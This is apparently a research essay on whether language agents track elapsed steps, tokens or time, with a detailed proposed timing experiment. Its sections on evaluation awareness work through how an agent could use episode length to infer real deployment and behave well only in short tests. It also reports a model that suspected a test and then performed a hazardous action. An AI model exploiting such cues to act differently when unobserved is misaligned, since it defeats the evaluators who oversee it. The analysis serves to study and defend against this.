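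These notices are an explicit clock. If they showed the larger total when Cognition turned on the larger window, Cognition had changed the clock's reading. Sonnet 4.5 may have been following its notices as Ferster and Skinner's pigeons followed the slit on the key. If so, its hurrying near the limit would show that it acts on a number in its input, but not that it can track anything without one.

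The underestimates are harder to explain, since the notices give correct figures. Relying on a notice between tool calls would make the model overestimate the space left, because it has used more tokens since the notice appeared. Sonnet 4.5 may have combined the notices with its own sense of how much space was left. Repeating Cognition's observations without the notices would show whether it had such a sense.

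Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour, which they call "context anxiety", in their own harness for long coding tasks. Anthropic reports that compaction did not solve the problem for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers had to clear the whole context window and start a fresh agent with written notes on the work so far. In its guidance from that period, Anthropic also suggested telling the model that the harness would compact its context automatically, so that it would not stop early.

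The engineers found that the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer behaved this way and that the resets had become what Anthropic calls "dead weight". They present this as an example of a model no longer needing part of its harness. But according to *Context windows*, only Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 receive the automatic notices. If Opus 4.5 ran without them at the time, the comparison can't show whether the new model or the lack of notices removed the hurry.

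Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions this later model occasionally trims its work, suggests a new session, or offers to summarize and hand over. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown where possible, or otherwise to add a reassurance that plenty of context remains. For a study of timing, the interesting cases would be any in which Fable 5 behaved this way without seeing a countdown.

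Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists Sonnet 4.5 as retired on Anthropic's own platforms. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an experimental feature that shows a model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Most current Claude models see a countdown only if the developer asks for one through this feature. In the worked example, a model has 100,000 tokens for a security review. It writes 5,000 tokens, leaving 95,000. It then reads a 2,800-token result and writes another 4,000 tokens, leaving 88,200. After a second result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000, it has 81,000 left. The harness resends the whole transcript with each request, but the countdown deducts each token only once.

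The countdown can also stop tracking the transcript's length, because server-side compaction during a task shortens the transcript while the tokens already used still count against the budget. If a developer's own software does the compacting, the developer has to state how much of the budget remains. An experimenter could then give two agents the same transcript but different countdowns to test how closely their pace follows the stated number.

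### Budget estimates in BAGEN

An agent that knows how much of its budget it has used still has to judge whether the rest will be enough. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on this judgment in four settings. In Sokoban, agents have 2,500 tokens to solve a puzzle by pushing boxes onto targets. In Search-R1, they have 3,500 tokens to answer questions that need several searches. In SWE-bench, they have at most 160 turns to fix reported bugs in real software. In Warehouse, they manage a simulated company for 24 weeks with limits on money, time and storage space.

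The team recorded complete runs, then replayed each one to the same model up to a given turn and asked whether the task could still succeed within the budget. The model answered "impossible" or gave a range for how much more it would need. In the three settings with token budgets, the prompt included the number of turns completed, the tokens used in each turn and the token limit.

The prompt therefore gave the agent the amount it had already used. An agent that has used 1,200 of 2,500 tokens can subtract to find that it has 1,300 left. It must still forecast how much work remains, which depends on its understanding of the task. *BAGEN* tests planning with an explicit clock, which is a separate ability from tracking elapsed steps without one.

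The table shows how often the models' ranges contained the true remaining amount, as a percentage of the cases in which the run succeeded.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 | 23 | 46 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 37 | 45 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 21 | 9 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44 | 21 | 36 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 0 | 11 | 17 |

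No model was best throughout, and the best result was only about one in two. Lin and colleagues conclude that estimating a budget is a different ability from completing the task, citing a correlation of about 0.35, but they give that figure for more than one pair of measures. The correlation between task success and correct ranges, calculated from the published results, is about 0.44 across the 15 combinations of model and setting that have a success rate. This is a moderate correlation in a small sample, and it is consistent with both shared and separate abilities.

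In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges that missed were usually too low. The models in *BAGEN* underestimated the tokens they would need, which would lead them to carry on too long, whereas Sonnet 4.5 stopped too soon because it underestimated the tokens it had left.

On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Lin and colleagues treat this as late recognition of failure. But some of those runs may still have been able to succeed at that point, which would make "possible" a reasonable answer even though they later failed.

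In Warehouse, the models' answers improved as runs went on. Lin and colleagues scored the yes-or-no judgments with a measure that gives equal weight to possible and impossible cases. Half the Warehouse cases were impossible, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 33.3%. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 33.3% on the first turn, but 63.2% and 64.9% over all turns.

Part of such an improvement could come from arithmetic. If a company has spent $30,000 after 3 of 12 turns, extrapolating at the same rate predicts another $90,000 of spending. Lin and colleagues compared the models with this kind of forecast, which needs only a turn count and a running total. The models predicted storage space better than the extrapolation did at most stages of a run, but the results for money were mixed. A model that beats the extrapolation must be using something about the task beyond the elapsed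 count.

Stopping whenever the model answers "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. GPT-5.2 Instant had the highest saving, but it ranged from 91% in Warehouse to 31% in Sokoban, 20% in SWE-bench and nothing in Search-R1. Warehouse also accounts for 176 of the 183 times that GPT-5.2 Instant answered "impossible" on a run that would have succeeded. Lin and colleagues chose the Warehouse targets after recording the runs and made half of them unreachable, so the high overall saving depends heavily on a setting they built to contain many failures.

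Training helped mostly on the task it covered. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Search-R1 and then tested it on Sokoban, where it kept 35% of its score and none of its ranges contained the true value. This result fits better with the model having learned how many tokens a typical search question uses than with it having gained a general sense of how fast it uses tokens, since more of the benefit should then have carried over.

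### How researchers test situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. Knowing how much context it has left is a small part of this. Recent evaluations focus on whether models recognize tests, because a model that behaves well only in tests would look safer than it is.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, from 2024, is an early example of testing by questions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes it as covering seven components of situational awareness. In one component, the model classifies short excerpts as coming from a test or from deployment, meaning real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a larger benchmark for this ability, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored nine models by the chance that each rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one,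 so guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes this prompted awareness from unprompted awareness, in which the model raises the possibility of a test without being asked. A good prompted score does not show what the model does in ordinary work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer when asked whether it is being tested does not reveal whether it had recognized the test during the original task. Similarly, asking a model how much time has passed does not reveal whether it was tracking time during the task.

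To measure unprompted awareness, researchers search transcripts for comments about being tested, usually with another language model as the judge. *Value Leakage* (2026) instructs the judge to give a rating from 1 to 7 and warns that the words "test" and "evaluate" don't always count, which matters for coding agents that run software tests. In an automated assessment of Sonnet 4.5, such comments appeared in about 13% of transcripts, especially when the scenario was strange. Nolan reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to this awareness.

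Comments give only a lower bound on how often models suspect a test, because a model can suspect one without writing so. According to *EvalDetectBench*, models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, though their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them. Probes don't depend on such comments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer.

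The prompts affect what such a probe detects. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) includes a comparison between school mathematics problems from a benchmark and real users' conversations. A model could tell these apart by subject or format without recognizing that it was being tested. According to the paper's title, larger models rely less on format and more on context, which could include the length of an episode.

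The scores described here measure whether a model recognizes a test, not whether it can tell step 20 from step 50 or would draw any conclusion from the difference.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous requests, either in a single exchange or while they controlled a simulated robot, where they acted, saw the result and acted again. Where the reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of the single exchanges but only 6% of the robot episodes. This difference is consistent with longer episodes seeming more real to models. But the two settings also differ in what the model sees and does, and most of the suspicious episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Comparing short and long episodes within the same setting would be far more informative.

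### Episode length as evidence of real use

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of tests and 40% of real tasks run past step 50. An agent that reaches step 51 then has evidence that it is in real use. By Bayes' rule,

odds of real use at step 51 = earlier odds × (0.40 / 0.05) = earlier odds × 8.

If the agent initially thought it had a 20% chance of being in real use (odds of 1 to 4), that probability rises to 67% (2 to 1) at step 51. If it started at 50%, the probability rises to 89%. An agent that behaved well only while it thought a test was likely could therefore pass every short test and behave differently late in a long task.

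To use this cue, the agent needs some idea of how long tests and real tasks usually take it, since this varies between models. On SWE-bench in *BAGEN*, Opus 4.7 took 12 turns on average and Qwen3-235B took 63. An agent as slow as Qwen3-235B would normally pass step 50 in that test, so passing it would do little to help the agent tell the test from a real task. A known cap would be more useful. The same runs could not exceed 160 turns, so an agent at turn 161 could rule out that setup.

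The agent also needs to know roughly which step it has reached. Suppose it judges once per episode, as it writes its final report, whether it has passed step 50. Let *h* be the chance that it correctly says yes after a long episode and *f* the chance that it wrongly says yes after a short one. The odds of real use are then multiplied by

(0.40*h* + 0.60*f*) / (0.05*h* + 0.95*f*).

| Says "past 50" after a long episode (*h*) | Says "past 50" after a short episode (*f*) | Says "past 50" in real tasks | Says "past 50" in tests | Odds multiplied by |
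|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| 90% | 10% | 42% | 14% | 3 |
| 80% | 20% | 44% | 23% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 30% | 46% | 32% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Even an error rate of 10% cuts the factor from 8 to 3, because long tests are rare. Out of 100 tests, the agent correctly judges on average that 4.5 of the 5 long ones have passed step 50, and wrongly judges that 9.5 of the 95 short ones have. Most of the tests that the agent thinks have passed step 50 are therefore short.

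The error rates depend on where episodes end. If an agent's estimates have normally distributed errors and a coefficient of variation of 0.20, their standard deviation at step 40 is 8 steps, and the agent would wrongly think it had passed step 50 about 11% of the time. At step 20 the standard deviation is 4 steps, and it would almost never make that mistake. A rough sense of elapsed steps would therefore preserve most of the cue's value if nearly all short tests end by step 20, but the agent would need to be more precise if many end at around 40.

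The harness can add to the noise or remove it. Compaction could make a long episode look short, although a summary of earlier work at the top of the transcript is a sign that the episode has been long. A harness that numbers the steps removes the noise, so the agent can use the cue without a sense of elapsed steps.

### Tracking steps without suspecting a test

An agent has ordinary reasons to track its steps, such as dividing its effort between the parts of a job, stopping before a deadline and noticing when it has tried the same repair too often. In Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations, agents reached deals far more often under a turn limit than under a time limit, but that result is no evidence that they suspected a test. Treating good step tracking as a warning sign would penalize an agent for a skill that its users want.

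Nolan's article presents Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests and its concern about remaining context as two aspects of its situational awareness. Both fit the definition, but they rest on different evidence. A token count in the model's input can explain its behaviour near its limit. In the example Nolan quotes, the model suspected a test because of how the user argued. The model objected that people don't really change their minds like that. A model can spot a contrived scenario at the first step, before there is any elapsed time to track, and an agent could know that it was at step 51 without ever using that to judge whether the task is real.

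Recognizing a test doesn't show that a model intends to exploit it either. In one *SayDo* episode, the model wrote that the environment was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct. It then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and carried out the hazardous instruction. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes with suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of those without, but *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.

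To link step tracking to test recognition, an experimenter would first have to use a timing experiment to show that the agent can track steps without an explicit clock. The agent's suspicion that it is being tested would then have to fall as it completed more steps, with the task, the wording and the length of the transcript unchanged. Ideally, the experimenter would ask a copy of the agent whether it suspects a test, so that the question could not affect the original run. If altering only the agent's internal estimate of its current step also changed its suspicion, that would be stronger evidence that the estimate was responsible.

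Researchers can test whether a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated affects its behavior by changing that suspicion directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed reasoning about evaluations, which changed how often models took covert actions. It also reports that Abdelnabi and Salem altered test awareness and found effects that varied in size and direction between models. If an agent misbehaves late in an episode because it has decided that the task is real, holding its suspicion constant should remove the effect of the step count.

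Without that control, misbehaviour late in an episode would be easy to misread. *Context windows* notes that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, so an agent that breaks a safety rule at step 60 may have forgotten the rule. Evaluators could check for this by giving the agent a second instruction at the same time as the safety rule but unrelated to safety, such as a required format for file names. Forgetting is the more likely cause if the agent starts to ignore both at the same point. If it breaks only the safety rule, a change in its view of the situation becomes more plausible.

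Evaluators can also weaken run length as a cue without knowing whether agents use it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* argues that if tests and deployment contain the same tasks, suspicion caused by the tasks themselves should arise equally in both, and the tests remain representative. Likewise, if 40% of runs went past step 50 in both tests and deployment, reaching step 51 would not change the odds of real use (0.40/0.40 = 1), however well the agent counted.

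## A timing experiment for a language agent, worked through

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have used a peak procedure or temporal bisection on a language agent. The experiment below is therefore a proposal, with suggested settings and predicted results.

Several published studies come close to this experiment. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, but they stated the time in the prompt and gave the agents access to a clock. On one science question, Fable 5.1 had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request and then kept calling the clock until the time was up. They also ran each agent only once per task and duration, so their data don't show how much an agent's response to one interval varies from trial to trial. *Chronocooked* has hidden intervals and repeated trials, but its agents have no language. Ma and colleagues took their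 methods from research on human perception, but their models judged the length of other people's meetings from transcripts.

### The task

The agent reads a series of short, unrelated passages. After each passage it answers "next" or "try", and the harness sends another passage. One answer and the passage that follows it make up one step. Every trial opens with one of four codes, such as "K7". Each code has a different target N of 10, 20, 40 or 80 steps, which the agent has to learn from its rewards.

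On an ordinary trial, a try before step N earns nothing. The first try at or after step N earns 100 points, minus 2 for each step past N, and ends the trial. Each try also loses the agent 1 point. Without that penalty, the agent could try at every step without keeping track of time, as in *Chronocooked*. If lateness weren't penalized, the agent would do best to wait until well past step N and then try once.

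With these prices, trying now instead of one step later saves 2 points if the reward is available and wastes 1 point if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that it is available, a try is worthwhile when

2*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/3.

An agent that counts perfectly should therefore try once, at step N, while an agent that is unsure of the step should make several tries around step N, much like a rat on the peak procedure. An agent that tried at every step would keep 90 of its 100 points at N = 10 but only 20 at N = 80.

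The prices are the same for every N. This avoids an objection that Deverett and colleagues faced, which was that their reward rule could itself train scalar variability into an agent.

One trial in four is a probe trial, in which no try is rewarded and the trial ends after a random number of steps between 3N and 4N (60 to 80 steps for N = 20). The experimenter records when the agent starts and stops trying, and takes the midpoint as the step at which it expected the reward.

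The agent learns by reinforcement learning, so the experimenter must be able to change the model's weights. The points go to the training algorithm and never appear in the transcript, because the agent could use a running score as a clock. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and starts every test trial in a fresh context, so the agent can't look back at earlier trials.

The experimenter should train one model on all four targets, so that its coefficients of variation (CVs) describe a single subject. They should train several copies this way but analyze each separately. Pooling the copies would mix the differences between them with the variation within each one, as happened in *Chronocooked*.

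### Separating steps, tokens and seconds

During training, every step adds 50 tokens to the transcript and takes 3 seconds. At N = 20, the reward becomes available after 20 steps, 1,000 tokens and 60 seconds, so an agent that peaks at step 20 could be tracking any of the three. On probe trials after training, the harness changes the length of the passages or the delay between them. The table shows the step at which an agent tracking each quantity should peak.

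| Each step on the probe trial | Step tracker | Token tracker | Wall-clock tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 3 seconds (as in training) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 tokens, 3 seconds | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 tokens, 3 seconds | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 tokens, 12 seconds | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 tokens, 1.5 seconds | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A token tracker expects the reward at 1,000 tokens, which it reaches in five steps when each passage is 200 tokens long and in 40 steps when each is 25. The 25-token condition helps rule out the possibility that unfamiliar passages make the agent try early. That could make the peak earlier when passages are longer, but it probably wouldn't delay the peak to step 40 when they are shorter.

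The spread should change along with the peak. If a token tracker has a CV of 0.20, its standard deviation in training is 200 tokens, or 4 steps. With 200-token passages, the standard deviation is still 200 tokens, but that is now 1 step. If the peak moved to step 5 but the spread stayed at 4 steps, the agent would be doing something other than tracking tokens.

A model takes slightly longer to process a longer passage, so the harness has to hold each passage until the full 3 seconds are up. The two conditions that change the delay are mainly a check on the apparatus. Waiting adds nothing to the model's input, so if the peak moved to step 5 with 12-second steps, as if the model were tracking wall-clock time, the experimenter should look for a leak, such as a timestamp in a message header.

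The peak could also land in between. Light, Cotten and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Evidence for a Mixed Timing and Counting Strategy in Mice* that mice both timed and counted when they had to press one lever a set number of times before a second lever would deliver a reward. An agent might similarly respond when the average of two fractions, steps out of 20 and tokens out of 1,000, reaches 1. With 200-token passages, the fractions after *k* steps are *k*/20 and *k*/5. Their average is *k*/8, so the peak comes at step 8. An agent that used steps on some trials and tokens on others would instead produce two peaks, at steps 5 and 20.

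If the three quantities always rise together during training, the experiment shows which one the agent picks up, but not which ones it can use. To test whether it can track steps, the experimenter would train another copy with passages of random length and delays of random duration, so that only the number of steps predicts the reward. To test whether it can track tokens, the experimenter would train a copy whose reward depends on the token total. Researchers did much the same with pigeons when they put blackouts of random length between responses.

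### A bisection version

In the bisection version, the agent answers "next" after each passage until the harness prompts it to choose between two codes. One code is rewarded after a short trial of 10 steps and the other after a long trial of 40. Each step has 50 tokens and takes 3 seconds, so the short trial has 500 tokens and lasts 30 seconds, and the long one has 2,000 tokens and lasts 120 seconds.

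On test trials, one of the three quantities varies while the other two stay at the geometric mean of their trained values (20 steps, 1,000 tokens or 60 seconds). Meck and Church used the same method to separate the number of noise bursts from elapsed seconds.

| What varies | Steps | Tokens per step | Seconds per step | Total tokens | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 to 40 | 100 down to 25 | 6 down to 1.5 | 1,000 | 60 |
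| Tokens | 20 | 25 to 100 | 3 | 500 to 2,000 | 60 |
| Seconds | 20 | 50 | 1.5 to 6 | 1,000 | 30 to 120 |

If the agent tracks steps, its choices should change from "short" to "long" as the steps increase and stay roughly constant in the other two series. If it tracks tokens, its choices should change only in the token series. If it had learned both, as the rats did with bursts and seconds, "long" choices would become more frequent in both the step series and the token series.

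In bisection, the agent makes one choice per trial, so it can't gain by trying constantly, and the experimenter doesn't need to penalize each attempt. But an agent trained only on 10 and 40 steps needs just one boundary somewhere between them. Testing Weber's law takes several pairs with the same ratio, such as 5 and 20, 10 and 40, and 20 and 80. If the law holds, the curves for the three pairs should coincide when the experimenter divides each length by the shorter trained length in its pair.

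The analysis also has to allow for lapses, which are trials on which the agent chooses carelessly. Otherwise, lapses would flatten the agent's curve and make its timing look less precise than it was. The model Meck and Church fitted to their rats assumed that a rat paid attention to the signal on 80% of trials and guessed on the rest, so the model's curves ran from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1.

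### Explicit clocks

Ordinary transcripts contain many incidental clues to how much time has passed. Besides test run times and file dates, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* lists version histories, build logs and the agents' own remarks, such as "this should take about ten minutes". A timing experiment has to exclude all of these.

The reading task excludes most of them because the agent has no shell. Numbered messages, notices about the token budget and passages that mention the time might remain. The experimenter should save the exact text that reaches the model and search it for anything that increases steadily during a trial.

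To confirm that the method can detect an agent that reads a clock, the experimenter also trains one copy with a visible step counter and then makes the counter advance by two at every step. If that copy relies on the counter, its peak for N = 20 should move to step 10.

### Counting in words

Hinton and Rao (2004) reported in *One-thousandone … one-thousandtwo …* that counting violates the scalar property of human timing. *Reducing the tendency for chronometric counting in duration discrimination tasks* (Riemer, Vieweg and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to discourage counting, each with a drawback that has a close parallel in language agents.

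Researchers can give people a distracting second task, but this also takes attention away from the timing. For an agent, the second task could be to say whether each passage mentions an animal, but the effect would be hard to predict. Dai and Fan gave two models a second task while they counted identical items. Following a chain of pointers cut Claude Sonnet 5's counting limit to 67% of its usual value, and applying a rule to a grid cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's to 81%, though that drop was not clearly larger than the one from a control task of the same length. Most of the other second tasks made little difference.

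People can also repeat a meaningless syllable aloud, which keeps them from saying numbers to themselves, but they can count the syllables instead. Similarly, an agent that has to answer "next" every time leaves answers in its transcript that it can count.

Asking people not to count works only if they can and will comply, and if they agree with the researcher about what counting is. An agent might comply in its visible answers and still count in reasoning the experimenter can't see.

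The most direct control is to allow the agent no output except the single word. With an open model, the experimenter can verify that it writes nothing else. This isn't always possible with commercial models. Ma and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever they could, but in GPT-5 Mini they could only turn it down. GPT-5 Mini solved the text version of a maze task almost perfectly, although most models did worse on that version than on the picture version. Ma and colleagues attribute its success to the remaining reasoning.

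A condition with deliberate counting gives a useful comparison. Riemer and colleagues tested 52 people under instructions to count and not to count, and the judgments were more precise with counting. An experimenter could let the agent reason in writing and tell it to count the passages. If the agent responded the same way as in the ordinary condition, it would probably be counting in both.

### Countable lines in the transcript

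An agent that writes only "next" can still count its answers. Random line breaks inside the passages would stop it from counting lines, but it could still count the markers between turns.

Decoy markers can show whether the agent uses the real ones. The harness splits every passage in two and puts a false "next" between the halves, so each real step looks like two. An agent that counts markers should then peak at step 10 instead of 20. An agent that tracks tokens should still peak near step 20, as long as the harness shortens the passages to offset the tokens the extra marker adds.

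The experimenter could also change the separators between passages. One model in Dai and Fan's study counted the letter *a* correctly up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did. If a similar change greatly altered an agent's accuracy, the agent would probably be counting items rather than judging how much text had gone by.

### Random sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This randomness can produce scalar variability even in an agent that doesn't track elapsed time.

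Suppose an agent has learned only that tries should be rarer after some codes than after others, and at every step it tries with probability 1/N. Its first try comes at step N on average. The standard deviation is √(*N*(*N* − 1)), so the CV is

√(1 − 1/*N*),

which is 0.95 at N = 10 and 0.99 at N = 80. The average is correct and the CV is practically constant, although the agent behaves the same at every step of a trial. The full record of a probe trial exposes it, because its tries are spread evenly over the trial and have no peak. The analysis therefore can't rely on first tries alone.

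With an open model, the experimenter can also read the probability of "try" at every step, before the software picks a word at random. Alternatively, the software can always pick the most probable word, but then the passages have to differ from trial to trial. Otherwise all 200 trials would be identical, and the standard deviation would be zero.

### Context summaries

A probe trial at N = 80 can last 320 steps, or 64,000 tokens with 200-token passages. Some harnesses would compact the transcript before it reached that length, so the experimenter has to turn compaction off.

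Deliberately summarizing the transcript partway through a trial is a useful test, similar to switching off a rat's signal. At step 10 of a probe trial with N = 20, the harness replaces the transcript with the code and a note that the reading continues. The model has only its text to rely on, so it should start again from zero and peak at step 30. A peak at step 20 would mean that some clue to the first ten steps had survived. Including the number of passages read in the note would give the agent an explicit clock.

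### Imitation of published results

Bao and Srikumar, and Li and colleagues, found that models can give human-like judgments about time without timing anything. An agent that recognized the peak procedure might spread its tries the way a textbook describes.

The reading task doesn't mention levers, food or intervals. The agent loses a point for every unnecessary try, so imitating animal responses would lower its score. It would also be difficult, because to fake a CV of 0.20, the agent would have to produce the right spread over 200 trials without seeing the others during any one trial. Random sampling could produce that spread by itself, which is another reason to have the agent always pick the most probable word.

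The experimenter can also describe the task to an untrained copy of the model and ask it to predict the results. If it predicts a constant CV, the agent may still be imitating published animal results. The most convincing evidence would then come from conditions that the animal literature doesn't cover, such as passages that suddenly become four times as long.

### A melody study in which the prompt set the limit

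An experimenter who can reach a model only through an API can't train it with reinforcement learning. They can instead put examples of rewarded trials in the prompt, but these examples can affect the result more than the model does.

*Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abbood, Fu and Collier, 2026) tested 21 models that accept sound. It adapted an experiment in which people heard well-known tunes, such as "Happy Birthday", at many different speeds. People typically recognize these tunes when each note lasts between 160 and 1,280 milliseconds. At slower speeds they hear every note clearly but no longer hear the notes as a tune.

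None of the models could reliably name the tunes unaided, even at normal speed. With labelled examples in the prompt, seven did well enough to enter the main test. The examples played at 320 milliseconds per note, and most of the seven were most accurate at speeds within the human range. An experimenter who stopped there might have concluded that these models and people share a limit on how slowly a tune can be played and still be recognised.

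But Abbood and colleagues then changed the speed of the examples from 113 to 640 milliseconds per note, and the speed at which the models were most accurate shifted with it. They conclude that the recognition window in current models is "largely a property of the prompt". Replacing the tunes' titles with neutral codes such as "D4" raised peak accuracy from about 50% to more than 60%, and the models stopped choosing "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" too often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception to the main pattern because it identified even very slow tunes with about 80% accuracy.

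The models received each recording whole, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model can track elapsed time, but it is relevant here as a warning about method. If the peak in the reading task moves from step 20 to step 40 when the examples do, as it should, that shows only that the agent has used the examples. How the spread grows with N, and the largest N the agent can handle, should not depend on the prompt.

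The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with different wording, different codes and a different number of examples. If the CV at N = 20 is 0.20 with one prompt and 0.40 with another, neither figure describes the model. Ma and colleagues saw a related effect. When they kept earlier trials in the context, models' estimates shifted towards the middle of the range they had seen. An agent with examples for all four targets might similarly try too late at N = 10 and too early at N = 80. Training the weights doesn't entirely remove the problem, since the mix of training trials could have the same effect.

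### The objection that the agent can reread its transcript

The most serious objection is that a language model receives its whole transcript again at every step and can recount the passages each time, whereas a pigeon can't look back over the past minute. On this view, the experiment would at best show that the agent counts, which isn't interval timing.

The factual part of the objection is correct. We still don't know how the model gets from the text to a decision to try, but its errors are evidence about that.

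An agent that counted exactly would try at step N every time, until N exceeded what it could count. In Dai and Fan's study, the median model was exact up to about 50 items and then failed abruptly. An agent with that limit would show no spread at N = 10, 20 or 40 and large errors at N = 80. Some models made a more distinctive error past their limits, giving counts exactly 100 too low. With a target of 160, an agent with that fault would have a count of 60 at step 160 and would not try until step 260. In Gemini 3.7 Flash, the error persisted when Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words or in separate digits, so it doesn't come from writing down the final number and might also affect an agent that acts on a count without stating it.

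An agent that overlooked individual passages at random would make errors that partly cancel. If it had a 10% chance of missing each passage, its standard deviation would be about 1.1 steps at N = 10 and 3.0 at N = 80, so the CV would fall from 0.11 to 0.04. An agent that judged the transcript's length from a rough impression might be off by the same percentage at every N, which would keep its CV constant. An experimenter could distinguish all three agents even though each rereads the transcript.

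Proportional errors don't show that the agent keeps a running clock, however. Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that represent larger character counts cover wider ranges, so the error in a fresh estimate from the text could also grow in proportion to the count. An accumulator with a variable speed would produce the same spread. Perfect timing doesn't identify the method either, because an agent that always tries at step N might recount every time or carry a total forward. The 2019 recurrent agent, for example, was almost exact because it had an internal clock.

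Telling these cases apart requires changing the model's internal states, for example by copying those from a longer trial into a shorter one. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know whether an agent will notice that it has taken 40 steps, unless the harness compacts the transcript. An agent that relies on recounting can then no longer count the earlier steps.

### How many trials are enough

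To call an agent's spread proportional, an experimenter has to measure it precisely enough to exclude the alternatives. *Visual Enumeration Remains Challenging for Multimodal Generative AI* (2024) plots the spread of AI models' number estimates against their mean on logarithmic axes and counts a result as scalar if the slope doesn't differ significantly from 1. Under this rule, a slope can pass because it is close to 1 or because it was measured too imprecisely to distinguish it from 1. GPT-4V passed with a slope of 1.23 for one kind of picture and failed with 0.73 for another. DALL-E 2 passed with 0.82 for pictures of dots and failed with 1.49 for butterflies.

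If responses are independent and roughly normal, the relative standard error of a standard deviation from *n* trials is about

1/√(2(*n* − 1)).

With 200 trials, the relative standard error of the measured standard deviation is 1/√398, or 5%. If the true standard deviation is 4 steps, the measured one will fall between 3.6 and 4.4 about 95% of the time. With 50 trials the error would be 10%, and with 25 it would be 14%.

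If the spread is measured with a standard error of 5% at four targets, each double the one before, the slope on logarithmic axes is known to within about 0.06 either way, with 95% confidence. That is ample to distinguish a slope of 0.5 from a slope of 1. The two middle targets also help detect a mixture of constant and proportional errors. Such a mixture can match independent errors at both ends of the range, for example with standard deviations of 2.0 steps at N = 10 and 5.7 at N = 80. But at N = 20 and N = 40, the mixture's spread would be 18% smaller, a difference of more than three standard errors.

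The 5% figure depends on the shape of the distribution. For *n* trials, the relative error is about √((*κ* − 1)/(4*n*)), where *κ* is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution but can be 9 for waiting times with a long tail. The error then doubles to 10%, and the experimenter would need 800 trials to bring it back to 5%. For very precise agents, rounding also adds error, because tries can fall only on whole steps. A true standard deviation of 0.5 steps in the start times would be measured as about 0.58.

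Running two hundred probe trials at each of the four targets would take about 105,000 steps. At 3 seconds per step, the trials would take 88 hours in sequence, or less if they run in parallel. Because the harness resends the transcript at every step, the model would receive roughly 520 million input tokens, most of which could come from a cache.

### What each outcome would mean

In the table, "slope" means the slope of the standard deviation against N on logarithmic axes.

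| Result | Most likely reading | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tries spread evenly over probe trials | The agent doesn't act on elapsed steps, tokens or seconds | It may track them, but find tries too cheap to ration |
| Peak at the same step for every N | A fixed habit | Longer training might change it |
| Peak at N, no spread up to some N, then large errors | Exact counting with a limit | Whether the agent recounts or carries a total forward |
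| Peak at N, slope near 0 | An error of fixed size, perhaps in acting on the estimate | Which part of the process causes it |
| Peak at N, slope near 0.5 | Small independent errors, such as overlooked passages | Whether the agent recounts or carries a total forward |
| Peak at N, slope near 1 | An estimate with proportional error, as in animals | A rough fresh estimate from the text, or imitation |
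| Peak at step 5 with 200-token passages (N = 20) | The agent tracks the amount of text | Whether it tracks tokens, words or characters |
| Peak at step 10 with decoy markers (N = 20) | The agent counts markers | Which markers it uses |
| Peak at step 5 with 12-second steps (N = 20) | A hidden clock | Where the clock is |
| Peak at N only when the agent can write | Counting in written reasoning | Whether training without writing would teach another method |
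| Spread differs as much between prompts as between targets | The prompt sets the precision | Whether the model has a stable limit of its own |

Several rows can apply to one agent. For example, an agent that tracks tokens with proportional error would peak at step 5 with the longer passages and have a slope near 1 in the ordinary condition.

Given Dai and Fan's results, a capable model seems most likely to count exactly at the shorter targets. Its spread would then be zero, which has no logarithm, so the experimenter could not calculate a slope without raising N until errors appeared or making the markers harder to count.
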